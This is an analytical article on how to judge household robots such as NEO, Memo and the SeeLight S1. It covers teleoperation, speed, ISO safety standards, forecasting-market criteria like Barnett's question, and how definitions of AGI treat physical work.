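| Remote rescue | An operator frees a stuck robot, then returns control to it | Help; record each rescue and how long it took |

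Spoken coaching is the hardest kind of help to classify. It should count against a robot if a competent person, new to the house, would not have needed the same information. Telling the robot where the towels go shouldn't count, because a human cleaner would also have to ask, but telling it how to open the cupboard should.

Resets between trials are harmless when the tester only restores the starting arrangement, but they can still hide a weakness. If an engineer recentres the robot in front of the table before it folds each towel, the trials don't show whether it could fold a basketful unaided.

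Remote rescue by human operators is common in commercial work. Epoch AI reports that, according to Loki Robotics, the company's cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but many unusual situations required teleoperation. Such a service can be good value for the customer even if the robot isn't fully autonomous.

The share of chores a robot does unaided and the share of working time an operator spends helping describe this kind of help better together than either does alone. Suppose each chore takes 30 minutes, and one in ten needs six minutes of remote help. The robot does 90% of its chores unaided, and help averages 0.6 minutes per chore, or 2% of the working time. One operator could in principle look after 50 robots, though in practice the number would be lower because some robots would get stuck at the same time. If each rescue took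 the full 30 minutes, the robot would still do 90% of its chores unaided, but an operator could look after only ten robots.

### NEO's remote operators

1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to the product page, *NEO*, the robot "works autonomously by default", and owners can schedule a 1X expert for any chore it hasn't learned. To use this "Expert Mode", the owner chooses a job and a time in an app. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset then controls the robot to do the job, and 1X uses the session as training data.

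How much NEO does on its own by default is less clear. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern spent a day with the robot, which put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from a fridge. A teleoperator did all of it, as the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра recounts in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

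Little had changed a year later. *Home robots already walk* (The Next Web, July 2026) reports that NEO had new hands with a sense of touch, but that 1X still offered Expert Mode and the robot's autonomy was "still a work in progress". In October, Компьютерра reported that NEO comes able to open doors, fetch things, switch on lights and find its way around, but needs further training for laundry, cleaning and kitchen work. 1X has started full production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

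Under the counting rules above, none of the chores Stern saw would count as NEO's own work. A test of NEO should report the share of chores it does alone, the share it does with an expert, and the share it can't do either way.

The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to do physical work from a distance. That could be a good business for hotels or care homes, but it would be difficult at NEO's current price. An operator who did all 20 weekly hours of chores in the invented household would work about 87 hours a month. The $499 monthly fee comes to less than $6 for each of those hours, and 1X also has to pay for the robot. Either the software has to take over most of the work, or customers will get far fewer than 20 hours of help a week.

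Remote help also reduces the owner's privacy. 1X lets owners approve each session, blur people in the video and close off rooms. A light on the robot's head shows when an operator is connected. A standard should require a record of how long outsiders can see into the home, as well as how long they steer the robot.

If the sessions do train NEO to work alone, it should need less help each month. 1X could show this by publishing each month's minutes of expert help per hour of chores for the same group of homes.

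### When slow work is good enough

Robots are usually 3 to 10 times slower than people at the tasks Epoch AI reviewed. In a home this often doesn't matter. If a robot takes half an hour to fold the laundry while its owner is out, the owner still saves the time they would have spent folding it.

The delays add up, though, if one robot does everything. A robot that takes five times as long as a person would need 100 hours for the invented household's 20 hours of weekly chores. It could fit that into the week's 168 hours if it worked through most nights. A robot that takes ten times as long would need 200 hours, so it could never catch up. If the family wants the robot to work only during the 40 hours a week when they are out, it can take at most twice as long as a person. A time limit for each chore should therefore come with a limit for the whole week's work.

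Some chores also have deadlines. Pasta overcooks if a robot takes too long to find the colander, and a family that eats at seven needs the table set by then.

On a production line, a robot has to keep up with the machines and people on either side of it. If a parcel arrives every three seconds and a robot needs twelve seconds for each, it will miss three in four, however many hours it works. The operator would have to slow the line or install four robots. Figure's humanoid was roughly this slow when it sorted parcels in an hour-long film, working at about a quarter of an average person's speed with about 95% accuracy.

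A slow robot can compensate by working longer hours if the work can wait. At 60% of human speed, DYNA's figure for napkins, a robot working 16 hours a day does as much as a person does in 9.6 hours. At a quarter of human speed, a robot working 20 hours a day does only as much as a person does in five.

Comparisons with human speed need careful definitions. DYNA's robot folded 850 napkins a day, an average of one every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, a person would take a minute to fold a napkin, which seems slow. DYNA may have timed only the folding, or compared the robot with a slow person. A tester should time both the robot and a practised worker over the whole job, including pauses and repairs.

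### Safety standards for robots near people

One clear benefit of a slow arm is that it does less harm. Its kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. Robot safety standards use this relationship.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. It gives a factory two main ways to let people work close to a moving robot without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops before the two can touch. In power and force limiting, contact is allowed, but the robot must not press or hit harder than a set limit for each part of the body. The revision incorporated the guidance in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that gives a limit of 140 newtons for a trapped hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and less than half that for the face.

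Keeping a robot away from people works poorly in a home. NEO walks at up to 1.4 metres a second, and safety engineers usually assume a person walks at 1.6. If the two approach each other and the robot takes a second to stop, it may have to start braking when they are three metres apart. In a narrow kitchen it would hardly ever move. A household robot therefore has to be safe to bump into, which is why 1X gives NEO a soft body and covers its joints so they can't pinch fingers.

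ISO 10218 applies to industrial settings. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers robots that help people in daily life, including mobile servant robots. Both standards rely on a risk assessment. The people responsible list the foreseeable uses and misuses, estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and reduce the risks that are too high.

This is difficult for a general-purpose robot because its maker can't list every job it will do. An arm that is harmless when holding a sponge can be dangerous when holding a bread knife or a pan of hot oil. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 therefore treats safety near people as a property of the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, rather than of the robot alone. The application changes whenever the robot takes on a new job. Its maker could limit what the robot may pick up, as 1X does, or assess whole classes of objects in advance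 and have the robot refuse to handle anything else.

The usual emergency stop, which cuts the power, is unsafe for a two-legged robot. An ordinary factory arm locks its brakes and stays put when it loses power, but a two-legged robot falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing or sit down first, and both require working motors and software. In Helix 02, the software that keeps the robot balanced is a neural network with 10 million parameters, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The network may balance the robot better than that code did, but a safety inspector can't check it line by line and has to rely much more on testing.

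ISO has been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. It was still a draft in 2025. It covers only industrial robots, so a legged robot in a home would need further rules, especially to protect children and pets, who can't be relied on to keep their distance.

A lighter robot does less damage when it falls. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, about half as much as its competitors according to Компьютерра, but it can carry another 25. 1X also reports a head injury score below 250 for NEO. Engineers use the same scale for car crashes, and US rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy. The score means little without a description of the collision, because a blow from a swinging hand is very different from a loaded robot falling on a toddler.

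The standard for general-purpose robots should leave most of these details to the safety standards and require a robot to meet the relevant ones before testing begins. During the test, the judge should record every fall and every hard contact with a person, even when the robot finishes the chore. If a robot fell once every 1,000 hours and did the chores as fast as a person, it would fall about once a year in the invented household. If it were five times slower, it would fall about five times a year.

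## Judging the robots of 2026 by a written standard

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has written a standard for household robots that covers chores, homes, users, failures, speed and evidence. It sets the rules for *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a question on Manifold about whether anyone will build such a robot before 1 January 2030. People on Manifold bet play money on future events, and the price of a "yes" serves as a rough probability. No robot had met the standard by early December 2026, though one was well within the failure limit for part of one chore.

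### What Barnett requires

The robot has to find its own way around a variety of homes. It must avoid furniture and pets, get through doorways and hallways, cope with carpet, tile and hardwood, and move around "multi-level spaces". Barnett also lists handling glassware safely under the same heading.

It also has to do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, care of indoor plants and basic pet care. A robot can pass if it skips only pet care or only cooking, but the choice matters a lot to the owner. In the invented household with 20 hours of chores a week, a robot that did everything on Barnett's list except pet care would cover 18.3 hours, while one that did everything except cooking would cover 12.7.

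The third group of requirements is about the people in the home. The robot has to learn their routines, follow instructions about how they want things cleaned or cooked, and respond to gestures as well as speech.

Under the standard, a robot given full instructions may fail at most 5% of the time on average. A failure is an error that a person would have to fix for the chore to reach "even a minimum level of satisfaction". The robot's work must be at least as good as most people's and take no more than 500% of the average human time, which most readers would read as five times as long. The robot must also recognise dangers such as electrical hazards and fire risks.

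The quality rule is much stricter than the failure rule. Leaving a duvet slightly crumpled doesn't count as a failure, because nobody has to fix it, but most people might have made the bed better. A robot could therefore keep its failure rate under 5% for years without meeting Barnett's standard.

Finally, independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies have to document all this in real homes with satisfied users, because a film from the manufacturer isn't enough.

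### What the wording leaves open

Barnett sets no maximum price, so a robot that cost $1 million could count. One trader suggested capping the price at the cost of hiring people for five years, and another replied that traders had already bet on the description as written. Actual prices are far below $1 million. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, and PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists Isaac 1, a home robot meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, at $7,999, or $449 a month. Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026) describes a San Francisco company that sends a humanoid to clean an apartment for $150 a visit.

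The wording doesn't require the robot to be on sale either. Some traders infer that it must be, because a robot can't have satisfied users unless people can buy or rent it. Others think a few selected households would be enough, as long as they don't belong to the developer.

The vaguest word is "complete". Barnett describes laundry as "sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing, and putting away clothes". A robot that can't iron fails if a complete chore includes all six steps, but one that folds might qualify if the steps are only examples. The dishwashing entry is easier to satisfy because it allows either using a dishwasher or washing by hand. Any chatbot can do the first step of the cooking entry, planning the meal, but the last step, serving it, requires a robot.

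The 5% limit is also an average, so a robot that never failed at four kinds of chore could fail a quarter of the time at the fifth and still meet it. Barnett doesn't specify how many homes or trials to average over.

He resolves these doubts at his own discretion, possibly after consulting experts. He can therefore reject a robot that meets the written standard but is plainly useless, which a fixed rule would not allow. But forecasters then have to predict his judgement as well as the progress of robots.

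A rival question, Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, leaves less to its judge's discretion. It requires a robot that is on public sale and works with no human "in the loop", and its long list of tasks includes walking a dog, changing a toddler's nappy and assembling furniture. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, the question's creator ruled the robot out on the grounds that it was mostly remote controlled.

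### Memo's laundry

The strongest evidence on the 5% limit comes from Memo, a robot with wheels, two arms and a telescoping spine, made by Sunday Robotics. In July 2026 Sunday tested its new model, ACT-2, on folding clothes in homes absent from the training data, using the same version of the model in every home. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) reports that Memo folded 778 of 785 garments successfully, or 99.1%. It failed on none of the shorts or polo shirts, one of 19 blouses and two of 54 pairs of leggings. Some clothes started inside out or in a heap on the floor.

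Sunday's stated margin of 0.3 points is about one standard error, so the usual 95% margin is about 0.7. Even with the wider margin, the failure rate per garment is far below 5%. Sunday had trained the model in its own laboratory until it reached 99%, so moving to unfamiliar homes made almost no difference. Figure's trial in 30 homes did not establish whether such a move affects performance.

Sunday attributes the result partly to broad pretraining, after which a single example can teach the model a new behaviour that carries over to other places. If that holds for other chores, it will matter more than the laundry result, because Sunday could fix a failure seen in one home by recording very little new data.

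By autumn, Sunday had put Memo to work in the homes of 20 customers from the waiting list for its trial programme, without training it further for any of the homes, 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Over several weeks, Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 jobs, and the hardware never broke down. Remote operators were involved for 0.2% of the working time, for less than three minutes at a time on average.

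The 99.1% figure is a share of garments and the 99.8% figure is a share of time, so neither is a success rate for the whole chore. The jobs averaged about 15 garments each. If Memo folds each garment successfully 99.1% of the time, independently of the others, it will fold all 15 successfully in 0.991¹⁵, or about 87%, of jobs. So if one badly folded shirt spoils the job, Memo fails about 13% of the time and misses Barnett's limit. Under his definition, one bad shirt probably doesn't spoil the job, since few owners would call a basket of 14 neat garments and one crumpled one unsatisfactory.

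The time figure needs a similar conversion. At July's median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, 1,860 garments take about 69 hours, and 0.2% of that is roughly eight minutes. If operators spent just under three minutes each time, they stepped in about three times, affecting at most 2.5% of jobs. If they spent one minute, they stepped in about eight times, affecting at most 6.6%. Sunday could settle this by publishing the number of jobs that needed an operator.

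Memo may also be too slow. Its time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment is within 500% of human time only if an average person takes at least 27 seconds. That is plausible for a blouse but slow for a T-shirt, and 312 of the 785 garments were T-shirts.

### The SeeLight S1's breakfast

The SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese company GigaAI, has attempted a wider range of chores, but the evidence that it does them reliably is much weaker. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a demonstration in Wuhan in June. On a spoken command, one S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. Meanwhile, a second S1 took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

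The "real home" was a model apartment of about 150 square metres, and the robots had learned these chores in nearly a month of training there. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that one design can do several jobs, but not that it can do them in a stranger's flat. Two robots divided the work, so it isn't clear that either could have done all of it. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that GigaAI planned to lend 100 robots to ordinary households for free from the third quarter.

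People who have tried robot housekeepers in China were less impressed. Shen and Du report complaints that robots took more than five minutes to tidy four books, took more than ten to fold one piece of clothing, and spilled water while picking up a mug. They don't make clear whether all of these complaints concern the S1. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt would miss Barnett's time limit unless the average person needed at least two minutes to do it.

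### The score, clause by clause

The table gives the best result from any robot for each clause. This is generous, because Barnett asks for a single robot that meets every clause.

| Clause | Best evidence by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around varied homes | Figure's humanoid worked in 30 unfamiliar homes | Partly shown; results for stairs and pets missing |
| Handling fragile things | Memo put wine glasses in a dishwasher | Shown in demonstrations |
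| Cleaning | Figure's humanoid put away all the toys in 40% of trials | Falls short |
| Laundry | Memo folded 99.1% of garments; an S1 also emptied a dryer and filled a wardrobe | Folding shown; ironing and a full wash missing |
| Dishwashing | Figure's humanoid, Memo and an S1 loaded dishwashers | Shown in demonstrations; reliability unknown |
| Cooking | An S1 heated chicken; a robot running π0.7 loaded an air fryer after coaching | Falls short |
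| Plants | A small humanoid watered plants, and some of the floor | Falls short |
| Pet care | None | Evidence missing |
| Adapting to users | Robots running π0.7 followed spoken coaching | Partly shown; learning of routines missing |
| At most 5% failures | Memo failed with 0.9% of garments; Figure's humanoid failed 44% of its trials | Met for folding clothes only |
| At most 500% of human time | Figure's humanoid loaded dishes about 40% slower than a person; Memo is close to the limit | Met for some jobs |
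| Quality of most people's work | Raters gave Memo's folding 4.72 out of 5 | Comparison with people missing |
| Recognising danger | 1X bars NEO from handling hot things | Evidence of recognition missing |
| Independent evidence | A reporter spent a day with NEO, but a teleoperator did the chores | Missing for autonomous work |

Tidying and pet care are both far from a pass. Figure's result is direct evidence of a shortfall in tidying, while the pet care row is empty, perhaps because nobody thought it worth a trial. Some pet care, such as putting dry food in a bowl, is probably easier than folding leggings, but grooming a reluctant cat is not.

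Developers have concentrated on the tasks customers ask for. Laundry folding and cleaning rank highest in consumer surveys, according to Epoch AI, while few people would buy a robot to repot plants. A company that wanted to meet the criteria in Barnett's question could probably add some of the missing skills quickly by collecting data on plant and pet care. Cooking would be much harder, but Barnett allows a robot to skip it.

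Such a company would still have to raise the other chores to 95%. Dishwashing looks closest after laundry. Memo's earlier model, ACT-1, carried dishes from a table to a dishwasher, held two wine glasses in one hand and picked up two pieces of cutlery at once. Sunday also had it clear dining tables in Airbnb homes where it had not trained. This goes beyond Figure's dishwasher work, which left out small cutlery. A buyer would still want a count for dishes like the one Sunday published for clothes.

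The independent evidence may arrive first, because any of the households now testing a Memo and giving Sunday feedback could publish a review. Sunday is already publicly documenting some of their experiences, but testimonials selected by a manufacturer would be weak evidence of Barnett's "high level of satisfaction among users".

### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

Barnett's question has a single yes-or-no answer for all the chores. Epoch AI's 2026 review instead places each of 14 tasks on a five-stage scale. The reviewers considered the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the best robot for each task.

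| Stage | Meaning | Industry | Homes | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
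| Validated in lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use has proved its economic value | Picking and placing varied items | | Working underwater |

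Navigation is ahead mainly because it tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Navigation also doesn't require delicate forces, and what a policy learns in simulation carries over to reality more reliably. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle, works in a harsher environment than a kitchen, but it doesn't have to pick anything up. It inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, which would otherwise require divers or remotely operated vehicles.

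At the other end of the scale, the tasks need several abilities at once. In the best furniture demonstration, a robot from Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. Epoch AI's cooking standard requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Zippy, a pair of robot arms, cooks meat for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, but people peel and cut the ingredients first.

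Some tasks, such as taking out the trash and connecting cables, rate low on the scale even though robots do parts of them well. Tesla's Optimus picked up a full trash bag and dropped it in an outdoor bin, and a wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried one out of a building by elevator. Neither took the bag out of its indoor bin or tied it shut. One cable-connecting system inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each, and the battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability with flexible cables in its factory. No robot has yet connected cables inside a cramped computer case, where it can hardly see.

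The laundry entry is out of date because later robots have done better. When the reviewers wrote it, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans, and commercial robots folded only uniform things such as towels. Memo's use in 20 homes amounts to a pilot deployment for ordinary clothes. The original task also included sheets and towels, which Sunday's counts leave out, so the pilot stage applies to only part of the task.

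The other household entries should probably stay where they are. Figure's humanoid has now tidied living rooms and made beds in a larger number of unfamiliar homes than any robot in the review, but it still fails too often for customers. The S1's breakfast doesn't move cooking up either, because heating pre-fried chicken doesn't require following a recipe.

Reliability alone isn't enough to put a task in the top stage. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes Generalist's statement that GEN-1 "crosses into production-level success rates". As Epoch AI uses the term, production also requires customers who pay for the work and find it worth the money.

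The same robot can also meet one standard and fail the other. The laundry task in the review allows a robot ten times as long as a person takes, while Barnett's limit is five times. A robot that takes eight times as long could therefore reach the review's highest stage without meeting Barnett's standard.

The reviewers' main conclusion was that transfer is the bottleneck between demonstrations and deployment. Memo's results suggest a narrower bottleneck. Transfer to a new home no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for folding clothes, but Sunday first had to bring that chore up to 99% in its laboratory. Sunday says that any skill its robot masters there can move to a customer's home, but so far it has shown this at 99% only for laundry. Developers still have to work on each chore in turn, and they have hardly tested some changes within a single home, such as a nearly full dishwasher or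 food dried onto plates.

### What forecasters expected

The price of "yes" on Barnett's question has changed considerably, though the question's wording has not. One trader noted a rise from 40% to 60% since August 2024, and by January 2025 the price on Manifold was 67%. It was 52% in July 2025, 53% in November and 49% in mid-December. The December price predates ACT-2, Memo's trial in customers' homes and Figure's 30-home trial, so it doesn't reflect how traders would respond to them.

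When one trader asked why the price hadn't risen in a year, another answered that people's timelines for AI had lengthened in general. Traders also disagreed about a video of Figure's new humanoid, which the company released in October 2025. One judged that the robot could do nearly everything on the laundry list except iron. Others replied that a company can fine-tune a robot for a video and choose the best take.

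A more basic disagreement is whether the obstacle is software or hardware. One trader argued that it is only software, because a person controlling a robot can already make it do nearly all these chores. Another thought it was hardware, because no home appliance with several motors in a row has ever stayed reliable for long, and robots break down from dirty sensors, worn grippers and frayed cables. Memo's trial without a breakdown is mildly encouraging about reliability, but 69 hours of folding across 20 homes is only about three and a half hours per home, too short to wear out a cable or cover a camera in cooking grease.

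Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a counterpart question on which forecasters predict a date instead of answering yes or no. In October and November 2025, the median of its 53 forecasters was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The figures are listed under related questions on Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about a robot that can change a baby's nappy. If the range covers the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on the site, the chance of success before 2030 was about 30%. Manifold's traders put it at around 50% at the time. Different people made the two forecasts, with different incentives, so even a careful standard doesn't produce an agreed probability.

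### How wording moves a forecast

Questions about similar robots have produced very different numbers.

| Question | Main conditions | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's household robot | Five kinds of chore, 5% failures, any price, before 2030 | 49% | December 2025 |
| Robot that learns from video | On sale for under $20,000, before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 |
| Childcare robot | Five childcare tasks, under $100,000, legal approval, by the end of 2030 | 8% | December 2025 |
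| Nappy-changing robot | On sale, reliable, safe and unassisted | Median July 2041 | Late 2025 |

The childcare robot is the fairest comparison with Barnett's, because both forecasts come from the same site and the same month. Manifold's *Robot Childcare by end of 2030* allows an extra year, yet its price was 41 points lower. Feeding a child and giving first aid are harder and riskier than watering plants. The question also requires approval under Californian and US law, so a capable robot would not count if it were still awaiting approval at the end of 2030. The market had only 27 traders, though, so the exact price means little.

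Metaculus sets one of the looser standards in its question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, which is about learning new tasks from video. The title specifies a price but no number of tasks or failure rate. Metaculus lists both the many robots that already cost less than $20,000 and "resolution criteria uncertainties" as reasons for a higher forecast, so the 74% forecast may partly reflect an expectation of lenient judging. The forecast for the same question was 45% in late 2025. The wording can't explain the rise, which came after a spring and summer of new robot models.

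Small changes to a list can matter as much as price or law. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2030 some robot has an 80% chance of mastering each of Barnett's six kinds of chore, and that the six are independent. The chance that it masters at least four is 90%, at least five 66%, and all six 26%. The chores are not actually independent, because a model that can do the dishes well is likely to do well at laundry too, and this brings the three numbers closer together. Barnett's choice to require five rather than six could still easily raise the chance by 20 percentage points.

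Adding conditions has a similar effect. A forecaster might see a 50% chance of a robot that can do the work, a 60% chance that such a robot would also be on sale in time, and a 70% chance that it would then cost less than $20,000. The chance of all three is only 21% (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). Two people with the same beliefs could report 50% and 21% if the first assumed that Barnett's robot only had to be able to do the work and the second assumed that it also had to be on sale for less than $20,000.

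Some newer questions avoid a single pass mark. *Questions by exmateriae* lists several written for a series with Epoch AI. One asks how many of a set of criteria for the spread of household robots in the United States will be met before 2033, and the estimate in early December 2026 was 3.77. If the industry narrowly missed one criterion, the others would still count, whereas under Barnett's rules a robot with a 6% failure rate gives the same answer as no robot at all.

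A clear question can also provide almost no evidence of a robot's ability. Manifold's *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes* required only one delivery to one customer by 30 June 2026. Traders gave that a 9% chance in April, and they were right to doubt it, since 1X was still planning its first deliveries that autumn. If a NEO had arrived in time, the answer would have been "yes" even if a remote operator had controlled the robot for every chore.

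## How definitions of AGI treat physical work

Barnett's standard for household robots doesn't mention AGI, so it leaves open whether a robot that met it would have to be an AGI. The answer depends first on the definition of AGI, since some definitions require a system to do manual work and others could include a system that can't pick up a cup.

### Definitions that leave physical work out

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind and drew six principles from them. One principle is that a definition should count cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill, but not physical tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not "a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI". Their "Competent AGI" does at least as well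 as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They think this level comes closest to most older definitions.

Morris and colleagues observe that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its others. This lag is a good practical reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving one of them out of the definition of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, at 10% each, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Motor skills and touch are not scored, because the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest task to manual work is moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which is worth 1%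 of the total.

This reason doesn't fully justify leaving out motor skills, since a robot with good enough hardware can still fail at a chore because of its software. But people don't usually think a pianist is more intelligent than a paralysed physicist, so a definition of intelligence can reasonably ignore motor skills.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Unlike their definition of AGI, this term covers physical tasks.

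Google DeepMind has since partly returned to counting physical abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties that an AGI should match. One of them, "generation", includes motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". The first version of the list doesn't cover the senses of touch, smell and temperature in detail, although Burnell and colleagues think all three could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing.

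It isn't clear whether a system with no motor control would fall short under this framework. Motor control is part of generation, which also covers writing, speech and operating a computer, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores within a faculty. Excellent writing could make up for a lack of motor control under a simple average, but not if every ability had to reach the human median.

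### Definitions that bring it in

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, covered some physical work. He described AGI as usable in "industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Cleaning, nursing and bricklaying are economically valuable, so the plain reading includes physical work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it shut down its robotics research division in 2021. But the closure came three years after the charter, so it is weak evidence of what the wording meant.

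Even on the plain reading, a system without a body may qualify because of the word "most". Suppose 40% of the value of all work comes from jobs that need hands. A system that outperformed people at everything else would cover the other 60% and meet the definition. If jobs that need hands made up 60% of the value instead, the same system would fail. AI could also change the share. If software made office work very cheap, manual work would probably account for more of the remaining value.

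Nilsson's employment test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do, rather than the value of the work. Nilsson's 2005 paper, as quoted by Foresight Institute, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a requirement that "AI programs must be able to perform" the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson's lecture slides list both "Maid and Housekeeping Cleaner" and "Computer Programmer", so software without a body could do some of the listed jobs but not all of them.

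The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) reports that Nilsson later required only the potential to automate jobs. Under that requirement, a capable system could still qualify if the law or its price kept it out of work. A system that can't control a robot still wouldn't qualify, because it has no potential to do jobs such as cleaning a hotel room.

Some tests for AGI require less physical work than they seem to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five tasks for an AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that a single system needs to succeed at only three of the five. The other four tasks are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form, so a system could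 pass without being able to cook.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's test for AGI requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and get a degree. A robot studying mathematics would need to find its way to lectures but would hardly have to handle any objects.

*Physical AI* sets a much more demanding goal, which it calls physical AGI. Such a system must "act effectively across tasks, environments, and embodiments" and learn more when its knowledge falls short, without a redesign for each task. A household robot that did every chore well would not qualify if its software worked on no other robot.

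### The model-car clause

The best-known forecasting question about AGI includes a robot task. On Metaculus, people predict the date of the first "general AI system", which has to meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in front of judges who are trying to expose it
- average at least 90% on a large exam covering many subjects
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try
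- have "general robotic capabilities" of the kind needed to build a model car.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules in full. Given "appropriate actuators" and "human-readable instructions", the system must be able to autonomously and satisfactorily assemble a "circa-2021 Ferrari 312 T4 1:8 scale automobile model" or an equivalent. A single demonstration is enough.

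The task is a good test of several skills. The robot has to match written instructions to small parts, pick the parts up, hold some in place while attaching others, and keep track of a long build. The phrase "appropriate actuators" lets the developer choose any arms and hands, so the clause mainly tests the software. The rules also require a "unified" system, which can, for example, report its progress aloud and identify objects as it builds. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of subsystems that each specialise in one of the conditions.

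One successful build can be fairly strong evidence of precision. Suppose the build takes 500 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If the robot succeeds on its only attempt, an observer can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than about 0.6% of steps (0.994⁵⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). But the rules don't limit the number of attempts. A robot that failed at 1% of steps would still finish about one build in 150 (0.99⁵⁰⁰), so a developer could keep trying until one worked.

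The clause leaves out most of what matters in a standard for general-purpose robots. It covers one job, which the robot can do at one bench, and sets no limit on time, failures or practice with the same kit. A developer could record hundreds of demonstrations of assembling this Ferrari, much as Physical Intelligence did for Holson's tasks. The robot would not have to work in an unfamiliar room or around people.

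The question can also resolve without anyone outside the company seeing a car, through either a "confident credible statement by its developers" that the system meets the conditions or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

The clause is still harder than Barnett's standard in one respect, because no household chore on his list requires such fine assembly. Epoch AI put a related task, assembling IKEA furniture, in the lowest of its five stages. A robot might therefore run a household well but be unable to build the Ferrari, or the reverse.

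### What the Metaculus dates show about robots

Metaculus also asks forecasters when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, with an easier Turing test and no robot task. The median forecast for this question is years earlier.

| When people made the forecast | Weakly general system | General system, with the car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | About 4 years 8 months |
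| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 3 years 2 months |

In the later forecast, the ranges Metaculus gives around the medians overlap. They run from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

The general question is harder in ways besides its robot task, and its Turing test may account for some of the roughly three-year delay that forecasters expect. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has no robot task, and in October 2025 its median was 10 May 2029. That is almost a year after the median that Metaculus showed in June 2026 for the weakly general system. The comparison is rough because forecasts for AI shifted a lot in the eight months between those dates.

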